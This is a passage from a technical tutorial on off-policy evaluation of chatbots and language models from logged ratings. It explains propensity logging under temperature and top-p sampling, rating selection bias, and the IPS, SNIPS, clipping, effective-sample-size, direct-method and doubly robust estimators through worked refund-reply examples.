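A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 makes the model a deterministic logging policy that always takes the most likely token. Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists other truncation rules, such as top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, and min-p, which keeps tokens whose probability is at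 least a given fraction of the top token's.

Here is a single step with four possible tokens.

| Token | Model's probability | At temperature 0.5 | Then with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 |

The propensity comes from the last column, but software may report the first. According to the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, its default log-probabilities come from the model's output before penalties, temperature and truncation. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns the values after these steps. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version included penalties and temperature, so logs from before and after an upgrade can hold different quantities under the same name. Such errors multiply over a response, so if the recorded probability is 5%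 too low at every token, the importance weight of a 100-token response will be too high by a factor of about 170.

Truncation also removes overlap. Suppose the logging policy uses top-p sampling that removes 5% of the probability at every step, and the target policy is the same model without truncation. The chance that the target policy generates 100 tokens without using a removed one is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so more than 99% of its 100-token responses could not have appeared in the log. If truncation removes only 1% at each step, the share is still 63%. Using the same top-p for both policies doesn't solve the problem when the models differ, because each keeps a different set of tokens.

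This problem also arose in training the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, which used importance weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes saving the set of tokens that truncation allowed at each step and restricting the new policy to that set, which made training more stable. In evaluation, the same restriction would change what is being estimated, because the result would describe a new model that can use only the tokens its predecessor could have used. For a log meant for evaluation, it is better to sample at temperature 1 without truncation for at least some prompts, if occasional odd responses are acceptable.

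The text alone is not enough to recover the propensity. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING. Retokenizing the text later may produce HAV and ING, which have different probabilities. Saving the original token IDs avoids this problem.

A developer can calculate a missing propensity years later by running the old model over the saved response, provided they have the exact tokens, the full context, the sampling settings and the model's weights. News sites rarely have this option. Developers also lose it if an outside company hosted the model and has since withdrawn it. Even when recalculation is possible, the result may differ slightly from the original probability, because programs for training and for generating text implement the same model differently. DeepSeek therefore takes the probabilities directly from the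 program that generated the text.

### When dissatisfied people rate more often

Few users rate a chatbot's responses, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then 40 satisfied users give a thumbs up and 40 dissatisfied users give a thumbs down, so the observed approval rate is 50% even though 80% of users are satisfied.

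A natural correction is to weight each rating by one over the chance of a rating in that context, for that action. Let $Y = 1$ if the user is satisfied and $R = 1$ if the user leaves a rating, and suppose the numbers above describe a single prompt and response. The overall chance of a rating is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$, so every rating gets a weight of 12.5. The weighted average is

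$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R\,Y}{P(R=1 \mid x,a)}\right] = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.08} = 0.5$$

Thumbs up and thumbs down get the same weight, so the estimate stays at 50%. The correct weights would be 20 for satisfied users and 5 for dissatisfied ones, but calculating them requires knowing how often each group stays silent, which isn't in the log. If only 20% of users were satisfied and the rating rates were reversed, the log would look the same, with 4% thumbs up, 4% thumbs down and 92% silence. Without further assumptions, the true satisfaction rate could be anything from 4% to 96%.

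Weighting does work when the chance of a rating depends only on logged variables. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) groups conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and combines the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. This removes the distortion that arises when, for example, coding questions attract more ratings than recipes do. The method assumes that within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, so it would not help in the example above.

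Analysts also cannot assume that the observed approval rate is too low. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) studied more than 170,000 chats with Samsung's customer service. The few customers who left ratings were overwhelmingly positive, but predictions based on the chat text suggest that most of the others would have given lower ratings. These predictions assume that the same words mean the same thing whether or not the customer leaves a rating, but they are still a good reason to doubt any fixed rule about the direction of the bias.

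Comparing two policies can be easier than measuring either. If the 5% and 20% response rates apply to both, the observed odds of approval are always a quarter of the true odds. A better policy with 90% satisfaction would show 69% approval, compared with 50% for the other policy, so the ranking is correct even though both approval rates are too low. The ranking is no longer reliable if one policy prompts users for feedback more often, or if its responses make satisfied users more willing to give feedback.

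The reliable remedy is to survey a random sample of the silent users. In the example, 760 of the 920 silent users are satisfied, or 83%. The survey would find this rate, and combining it with the 80 original ratings would recover the true 80%. Nearly everyone contacted has to answer, or the same problem returns on a smaller scale. Paid raters who must judge every response avoid the problem, although their standards may differ from those of users.

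### When users choose their own model

A similar problem arises when users pick a model from a menu. Suppose generous users give every response 0.9 and strict users give every response 0.5, and the two groups are equally large. If 80% of generous users choose model A and 80% of strict users choose model B, A's average rating is 0.82 and B's is 0.58, although the models are equally good. This is confounding, where something outside the log affects both the action and the reward. Weighting by how often users choose each model for a given prompt doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't reveal who is generous.

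*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes a design with three sources of data: a large log in which users chose the model, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator, which means running each candidate model on saved prompts to see what it writes.

They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify each model's value. The experiment shows how people score a given output $m$ for a context $x$, written $r^\star(x,m)$. The simulator shows which outputs model $a$ produces. The model's value in that context is then

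$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[\,r^\star(x,m)\,\big]$$

Random assignment breaks the link between user type and output style. In the ordinary log, generous users mostly see A's style, so a reward model fitted to it would learn that A's style earns high scores. In the experiment, both groups see both styles equally often. The large log isn't needed for this argument and can only make the estimates less noisy.

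The proof requires that the experiment cover the outputs the simulator produces and that its prompts come from the population of interest. The model may affect the rating only through its output, so users should not see the model's name. Each exchange must also stand alone, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden traits influence the later messages and therefore what the model writes.

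Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of combining the data on 48 news articles, each with summaries from 20 models. They used a language model to score the summaries and simulated four types of user who valued different qualities. Each method recommended a model for each new article. The table gives each method's average regret, which is the score lost by following its recommendation instead of using the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

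| Records in the log | Randomised labels | Log only | Experiment only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log clearly helped when there were only 20 randomised labels, about one per model, but with 200 the experiment did slightly better without it. Most of these gaps are too small to rely on. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 labels differs by 0.0030 between the two log sizes, presumably by chance.

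The methods ranked differently at estimating each model's average score. Averaging a fitted model's predictions gave a typical error of 0.084 with the experiment alone and 0.048 with either the log alone or the pooled data. The typical error was only 0.020 for a method that used the log to learn a compact description of the summaries and the experiment to learn how people score them. That method was also the worst at recommending a model for each article, so the quality of a method's recommendations is not a reliable guide to how well it estimates policy values.

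The log helps only if it contains information relevant to the reward. A second test used fixes for real software bugs. The method that learned its description from the log had slightly lower regret than the best log-based alternative when the reward depended on features such as the size of the fix. Its regret was 0.04 higher when the reward depended mainly on whether the fix worked.

Both tests created the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling one stored set of outputs, so they don't show how badly users' own choices distort real ratings. The log alone may have given fairly good results only because the simulated confounding was mild. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised test. A service that lets users choose a model could collect the necessary data by assigning a random model, without naming it, to a small share of requests.

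### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to a real chatbot. Seven students used it over several days to discuss data from their wearable devices. The log held 350 responses, 280 of them rated from one to five stars.

Ozolcer and Bae made the problem manageable by evaluating two decisions instead of the text: which tool to use, if any (web search, code or email), and whether to answer concisely or in detail. This leaves eight possible actions. Nobody had logged their probabilities, so the researchers fitted a classifier for each decision and multiplied the two classifiers' probabilities. The tool classifier was only moderately accurate, and its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.157 on average.

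They corrected for missing ratings by dividing by the estimated probability that the user would rate the response. This accounts for differences that the log records, such as users rating less often late in a conversation, but not for users who stay silent because of their opinion of the response. They also clipped importance weights at 50, replacing any larger weight with 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

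The policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, at 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The total combines user ratings, tool success and a measure of engagement, with weights that depend on the user's health literacy. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both user satisfaction and the unweighted sum of the other two measures, so a different choice of weights could reverse its lead.

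Ozolcer and Bae stress that heavy tool use seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, lowering their estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. But the pilot divided seven people into four groups, fewer than two per group on average, so this result may reflect one person's tastes. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge the small, narrow sample and the bias that reconstructed propensities can cause, and they don't claim to estimate effects over a whole conversation. They still consider the method stable enough to help choose policies without new user trials. The pilot can't establish that, because nobody deployed the policies to compare their estimated values with their real ones.

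## Reweighting logged rewards

Once a log includes the propensities, estimating the value of a different policy takes only arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot answers each refund request with one of three prepared replies, a, b or c, chosen at random with the same probabilities for every user. Each user then approves or disapproves of the reply. The chatbot's developer has ten records and is considering new probabilities.

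| Reply | Propensity | Target probability | Importance weight | Times shown | Approvals | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 6 | 3 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

A real developer would not know the values in the last column. Using them, the target policy's true value is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. The log's raw approval rate, 6 in 10, is close to this only by chance, because the logging policy's true value is 0.45.

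### Inverse propensity scoring

Write $q(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and $w = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the importance weight. Multiplying and dividing by the propensity gives

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,w\,r\,]$$

The division is legitimate only under overlap. The last expression is an average over data of the kind the log contains, so the IPS estimate

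$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i$$

equals $V(\pi)$ on average, whatever the relation between contexts, actions and rewards. In other words, it is unbiased.

The proof also holds only if the recorded propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues show that a wrong propensity multiplies an action's contribution by the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one. If the log listed c's propensity as 0.05 instead of 0.1, IPS would average 0.93 instead of 0.58, no matter how many records there were.

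With the correct propensities, the ten records give

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{3 \times 0.29 + 1 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 5}{10} \approx 1.24$$

An approval rate of 124% is impossible. The same formula gives a disapproval rate of 24%, so the two rates add up to 147% instead of 100%. Swaminathan and Joachims point out both problems in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. An IPS estimate can fall outside the range of the rewards, and adding a constant to every reward does not shift the estimate by that constant.

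Almost all of the error comes from reply c. Its two approvals contribute 1.00 to the estimate, whereas the target policy would earn $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ from c. Ten records contain one c on average, but this log has two, which doubles the contribution to 0.70. Both users also approved, although only 70% of users do, and that adds the other 0.30. Neither event is unusual. A log of ten contains at least two c records 26% of the time. In the 35% of logs that contain none, the IPS estimate averages only 0.26.

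The variance formula separates these kinds of luck. With $\sigma^2(x,a)$ for the variance of the reward when context and action are fixed, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2(x,a)] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(x,a)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[\,w\,q(x,a)]\Big)$$

The three terms measure the noise in people's judgements, the variation between contexts, and the randomness in which actions the logging policy drew. In the example they are 0.65, 0 and 1.01. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is therefore $\sqrt{1.66/10} \approx 0.41$ with ten records and 0.041 with a thousand.

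Wang and colleagues prove that when contexts rarely repeat and nothing is known about how rewards depend on them, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor. But that factor is about 700 in their proof, so the result does not rule out much better estimators in practice.

### Replay on uniformly random logs

Replay, the filtering method that Yahoo! used for news articles, is closely related to IPS. If the logging policy chose uniformly among $K$ articles and the target policy always picks one article in a given context, a record has weight $K$ when their choices match and 0 when they don't. IPS divides the weighted total of clicks by $n$, as though exactly $n/K$ records had matched. Replay divides the clicks on matching records by the actual number of matches, so its estimated click rate can't exceed 100%.

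Li and colleagues were left with roughly 2 million matching visits. They published only relative click rates, but if the true rate was 5%, the standard error would be about 0.015 percentage points. Spreading 10,000 human ratings over 20 prepared replies would leave 500 matches and a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Replay can also evaluate an algorithm that learns as it goes, by letting it learn only from records where its choice matches the logged one. To test the stability of the results, Li and colleagues ran three learning algorithms on 100 random halves of a day's log of over 4 million visits. The standard deviation of the estimated click rate was 2.4% of its mean for one algorithm and below 1.5% for the other two. They also give a counterexample in which a single run is almost uninformative. An algorithm that settles permanently on a good or a bad article, depending on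 its first visitor, may have an average click rate of 50%, yet every run gives 0% or 100%.

For the comparison with live traffic, Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by the same visitor as a single visit. They did this because visitors in the live test kept seeing the same winning article, while visitors in the random log saw a changing selection, and people probably click less on something they have already seen.

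Uniform logging is simple, but it wastes records on actions the target policy would never take. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this problem with a target policy that spreads its choices evenly over the ten best actions. The paper finds that with small samples, IPS on a uniform log often gives estimates near 0 or 1.

### Self-normalising

Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) extends replay's division by actual matches to any logging policy:

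$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Under overlap, the expected average weight is 1, because $\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x) = 1$. In the ten records it is 1.47, mostly because c appears more often than expected. Dividing the IPS estimate, 1.24, by this average gives the SNIPS estimate, 0.84. SNIPS is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it stays within their range. Its estimates of approval and disapproval, 84% and 16%, also add up to 100%.

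The estimate is still well above 0.58. SNIPS gives the c records 68% of the total weight, although the target policy would show c only 50% of the time. Even if c had exactly 50% of the weight, the approval rates in the log would give an estimate of 0.75. The remaining error comes from small samples of users, particularly for c, which only two users saw and both approved. The developer cannot discover that 30% of users dislike c by changing the weights of the three replies.

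SNIPS is biased, because the average weight is itself random, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the example it is about −0.03 with ten records and −0.0003 with a thousand. For large samples the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\,(r - V(\pi))^2\big]$$

For the three replies this is $0.69/n$, compared with $1.66/n$ for IPS. The noise in users' judgements contributes $0.65/n$ to both. The rest comes from random variation in which replies are logged, which contributes $1.01/n$ for IPS but only $0.04/n$ for SNIPS. An extra record of c adds a full reward to IPS, but it moves SNIPS only in proportion to the difference between c's reward and the average.

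Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, place both methods in one family. Choose a baseline $\beta$, subtract it from every reward before weighting, and add it back at the end:

$$\hat V_\beta = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(r_i - \beta), \qquad \beta^\star = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, wr)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

IPS has $\beta = 0$, and in large samples SNIPS behaves as if $\beta = V(\pi)$. Jeunen and Gupta prove that the best baseline, $\beta^\star$, gives an error no larger than that of SNIPS once the log is large enough. For the three replies, $\beta^\star$ is 0.71 and lowers the variance by only another 5%. On the ten records, the estimate using $\beta^\star$ is 0.90, which is further from the truth than the SNIPS estimate. Jeunen and Gupta call SNIPS a stable and convenient default for very small samples.

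The same algebra shows that self-normalising makes the estimate worse when $\beta^\star$ is closer to 0 than to $V(\pi)$, which happens if the largest weights fall on actions with low rewards. This would explain the mixed results in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), where self-normalising reduced the error in a setting with very large weights, made little difference in another, and slightly increased it in a third.

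IPS always equals SNIPS times the average weight, so a gap between the two is a useful warning. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a tutoring system that set much easier exercises in its early rounds than in its last. For the final policy, IPS came out below the reference value of 1.981 and SNIPS came out above it. IPS was low because it divides by the total number of records, including the early ones with small weights. SNIPS was high because it relied mainly on the late rounds, when rewards were high.

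Logs that span several versions of a language model could have the same problem. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, simulated a logging policy that learned to avoid the target policy's action in contexts that made up 40% of cases. This made the estimates very noisy, even with correct propensities. To reduce this noise, they give less weight to periods and contexts with weaker overlap.

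### Clipping

Clipping, which caps the weights at a threshold $M$, can only lower the estimate when rewards are non-negative. The bias is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\max(w - M,\, 0)\; r\,\big]$$

With $M = 3$, the estimate from the ten records is $(3 \times 0.29 + 1.5 + 2 \times 3)/10 \approx 0.84$. It matches the SNIPS estimate by coincidence, and the two would differ on a larger log.

| Method | Estimate from the ten records | Average over many logs of 1,000 | Standard error with 1,000 |
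|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.041 |
| SNIPS | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| IPS clipped at 3 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| New ratings of the target policy's replies | – | 0.58 | 0.016 |

Clipping the weights at 3 reduces variance about as much as SNIPS does, but its bias of −0.14 does not shrink as the log grows. Clipping therefore has a smaller mean squared error than IPS up to about 50 records and a larger one beyond that.

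Clipping can also reverse a ranking. Always showing c would earn 0.70 and always showing a would earn 0.40. With weights clipped at 3, the expected estimates are 0.21 for c and 0.40 for a, because clipping cuts the weight on c from 10 to 3 and leaves the weight on a at 1.4. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a more extreme case, where the logging policy takes the same one of 100 actions nearly every time and clipping underestimates every policy that mostly takes a different action. In general, clipping favours policies that resemble the logging policy, which is a serious fault when the purpose is to find a better policy.

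The share of records that clipping affects can be misleadingly small. In the health coach pilot, Ozolcer and Bae clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or one response in 350. If the average weight was near 1, as it should be, that one response could account for about a seventh of the total weight. The share of the total weight that clipping removes is a better number to report.

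Clipping is also less necessary when the logged propensities already limit the weights. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) simulated logs with no propensity below 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50. A variant of IPS designed to dampen large weights then had nearly the same error as plain IPS on all five datasets.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) expresses the precision lost to unequal weights as a number of records. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) interpret it to mean that SNIPS is about as good as averaging the rewards from that many records collected under the target policy.

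The usual formula follows from the variance of SNIPS. An average over the log with weights $w^2$ equals an average over the target policy's actions with weights $w$, so the variance is $\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\,(r - V(\pi))^2]$. If the size of a weight is unrelated to how far the reward lies from its mean, this splits into $\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)$. New data from the target policy would have variance $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)/n$, so the log is worth $n/\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$ new records. Estimating that from the logged weights gives

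$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{14.71^2}{6 \times 0.29^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2 + 2 \times 5^2} \approx 3.9$$

The ten records give about as much precision as four new ratings. For a log of 1,000 records, the formula gives about 333. Based on the exact variances, SNIPS would be as precise as 352 new ratings, so the approximation works well here. Plain IPS would be only as precise as 147.

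*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the usual formula for effective sample size relies on too many approximations to be trusted in general. The formula ignores bias and never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. It also uses only the weights, so it gives the same value for every reward. A log could be adequate for estimating approval but nearly useless for estimating how often a policy gives a dangerous reply, if such replies are rare.

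A more worrying failure is that the ESS can rise even when the log lacks a reply the target policy often uses. If the two records of reply c in the three-reply example had shown reply a instead, the log would contain nothing about c, which the target policy uses half the time, yet the ESS would rise from 3.9 to 5.4. The average weight would reveal the problem by falling to 0.53, so the two numbers are best read together.

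Li used the simulated logs to test whether a low ESS is a warning sign that an estimate has failed. When a failed estimate from one log was compared with a successful estimate from another, the failed one had the lower ESS about 85% of the time. ESS was much less useful for telling which of several policies a single log could evaluate reliably. When the propensities were poorly modeled, the failed estimates could even have the higher ESS.

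### When this is enough for human ratings

Netflix uses IPS under nearly ideal conditions. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) describe how the company chooses which of several images to show for a film or series. For a small share of traffic, the system picks an image at random with known probabilities and saves the exact propensity each time. In their experience, this is the most important reason their offline estimates track live results.

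They tested two changes to the model that picks the image: adding a numerical description of each image's content, and replacing five separate models, one per display format, with a single one. Together, the changes raised the IPS estimate by 5.7%, 1.7% and 1.1% on three formats and barely changed it on the other two. Each change alone raised the estimate by more than 1% on only one or two formats. In live tests of at least four weeks, only the combination had a statistically significant effect, raising the main metric by 0.127%. IPS identified the right version but predicted the size of the live gain poorly, partly because the live metric covers all formats at once.

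Human ratings can meet similar conditions when the system chooses between only a few options, for example which prepared reply to send, which of three models should answer, or whether to search the web. Each option needs enough ratings of its own, because reweighting doesn't remove the noise in people's judgements.

Knowing the propensities matters even more. In Li's simulations, IPS failed in 6.3% of settings with exact propensities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. The health coach results rely on estimated propensities, so they deserve extra caution.

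The target policy must also be fairly similar to the logging policy. If the chatbot's probabilities changed only from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the effective sample size of a large log would be 95% of its actual size. It is 33% with the original target policy and 10% with a policy that always shows c. Developers can sometimes choose a candidate policy that stays closer to the logging policy. For example, Ozolcer and Bae's policy of always using a tool picked the type of tool in the same proportions as the log, which kept the weights smaller.

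For the original target policy, a standard error of two percentage points takes about 1,730 old ratings with SNIPS or 610 new ones. If new ratings cost $1 to $10 each, an existing log of 1,730 ratings saves roughly $600 to $6,000. SNIPS is the sensible default for such a log, with the average weight and the ESS reported alongside the estimate. A doubly robust correction can reduce the error further when a model predicts the ratings reasonably well.

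Free-form text rarely meets these conditions because the weights multiply from token to token. If each of 100 tokens were an independent choice whose probabilities shifted only slightly, from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the log's effective size would be less than 1% of its actual size.

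## Adding a reward model

Importance weighting treats every rating separately. It does not use similarities between prompts, or the fact that people who approve of one polite apology will probably approve of another. A model that predicts ratings can use such patterns, and it can also predict ratings for responses that nobody rated. How much this helps depends on where the predictions are wrong.

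### The direct method

The direct method fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the expected reward to the log, then averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

An estimate based only on a reward model needs neither propensities nor importance weights, so it varies little from one log to the next. Its errors typically arise because developers fit the model to actions the logging policy chose, while the estimate depends on predictions for actions the target policy would choose. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that ordinary fitting takes no account of the target policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that policy would rarely choose.

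The news page with phone and pension articles shows how badly this can fail. The logging policy showed phone articles to 80% of visitors in each age group. Suppose the developer fits a model that predicts reward as the sum of an age effect and an article effect. With unlimited data, least squares gives these predictions.

| Visitor and article | Share of the log | True click rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
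| Young, phones | 40% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Old, phones | 40% | 2% | 3.4% |
| Young, pensions | 10% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Old, pensions | 10% | 8% | 2.4% |

The model's average prediction over the whole log is 5.8%, the same as the observed click rate, so a routine check would not reveal a problem. But the target policy shows phones to the young and pensions to the old. The direct method estimates this policy's value at 5.5% and so ranks it below the policy it should replace, although its true value is 9%. The model's predictions are off by 1.4 percentage points on the common combinations and 5.6 points on the rare ones, and the target policy chooses a rare combination for half its visitors.

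A model that let the effect of the article depend on age would solve the problem here. Weighting each record by its importance weight during fitting would also solve it, because only the two combinations the target policy uses would then count, and the simple model can match both. In practice, the developer rarely knows which pattern the model is missing. Jiang and Li (2016) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that it is generally impossible to estimate how far a given type of model is from the truth, which makes the bias hard to quantify.

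### Reward model scores are direct-method estimates

Scoring a new language model's responses with an RLHF reward model is the direct method. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the developer samples $N$ responses from the new model and averages their scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat q(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j), \qquad \tilde y_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j)$$

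In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) use the same name when the scores come from a judge. Responses are easy to generate, so $N$ can be very large. A large $N$ gives a precise estimate of the average score, but it does not reduce the gap between the score and what people would say.

The reward model learned from responses that an older policy wrote, so its scores are extrapolations if the new policy writes longer answers or uses a different style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows formally that the parameters that best predict preferences between old responses are generally not the best for predicting preferences between new ones, unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly. Labelling more old responses therefore doesn't remove the error. If developers also trained the new policy against the same reward model,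 overoptimisation makes the error larger.

When the researchers retrain the reward model, they weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' importance weights. In a small example, where actions are points on a plane and the network has four hidden units, refitting kept the reward model accurate as the policy changed. But in the language experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control their variance. This turns a weight of one million into about 1.01, so those experiments are a weak test of importance-weighted fitting on text.

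A reward model can also go wrong on familiar responses if it learned from the kind of confounded log that Jin and Syrgkanis studied.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged ratings to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

The correction applies IPS to the model's errors instead of to the rewards. It raises the estimate if people liked the logged responses more than the model predicted. Errors on responses that the target policy favours get more weight. If $\hat q = 0$ everywhere, the formula is plain IPS.

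To see when this is unbiased, let $\hat\pi_0$ be the recorded propensity, which may be wrong, and let $\varrho = \pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ be the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one. For a fixed context, the expected contribution of one record is

$$\sum_a \pi\,\hat q + \sum_a \pi_0\,\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi_0}\,(q - \hat q) \;=\; \sum_a \pi\,q \;+\; \sum_a \pi\,(1-\varrho)(\hat q - q)$$

The first term on the right is the true value. The rest is the bias, which Dudík and colleagues write as

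$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[(1-\varrho(x,a))\,(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a))\big]$$

The bias is an average of products, each with one factor for the error in the propensity and one for the error in the prediction. The product is zero if either factor is zero, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". When both factors are small, the product is smaller than either. If every recorded propensity is 10% too high and every prediction is 0.1 too high, the bias is about 0.009, compared with 0.1 for the direct method.

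The protection is weaker when the reward model and the recorded propensities both have large errors. In the example of the three refund replies, suppose a model fitted to earlier ratings predicts approval rates of 0.45 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c, when the true rates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. If the log lists c's propensity as 0.05 instead of 0.1, IPS averages 0.93 and the doubly robust estimator averages 0.63, while the true value is 0.58. The model removes most of the error, but the direct method, which ignores propensities, gives 0.54 and is slightly closer. Whenever a recorded propensity is less than half the true one, the correction for that action adds more error than it removes.

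Such mistakes are easy to make with text. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a doubly robust method to train on preference data. For one summarisation dataset, the researchers substituted an existing model for the policy that had written the summaries, and they acknowledge that the two differ. Their theory still holds if the preference model is correct. Xu and colleagues apply the same construction to win rates.

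When the log holds exact propensities, the doubly robust estimator is unbiased however poor the model is. The model then serves only to reduce noise. The variance formula for IPS still holds, except that its last term, for the randomness in which actions the logging policy drew, becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[\,w\,(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a))]$$

A good reward model can bring this term close to zero, but it can't reduce the first term, which is the noise in people's judgements multiplied by the squared weights.

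### The ten ratings again

The log of ten refund ratings shows how much that first term matters. The direct method gives

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = 0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

Three of the six users who saw reply a approved, when the model predicted 2.7. One of the two who saw b approved, as predicted. Both users who saw c approved, when the model predicted 1.2. Weighting these differences gives

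$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = 0.54 + \frac{0.29 \times 0.3 + 1.5 \times 0 + 5 \times 0.8}{10} \approx 0.95$$

This is better than the impossible 1.24 from IPS but still far above 0.58. If we self-normalise the correction, dividing by the sum of the weights (14.71) instead of by ten, the estimate is 0.82, compared with 0.84 from SNIPS, which uses no model.

Nearly all of the correction comes from the two users who saw c. Their approval is partly luck, but the estimator still multiplies it by five. A better model wouldn't help much. If the predictions were exactly right, the direct method would give 0.58, and the doubly robust estimator would still move it to 0.90. Double robustness protects against systematic errors from a wrong model or wrong propensities, but not against the random error that comes from a small sample with large weights.

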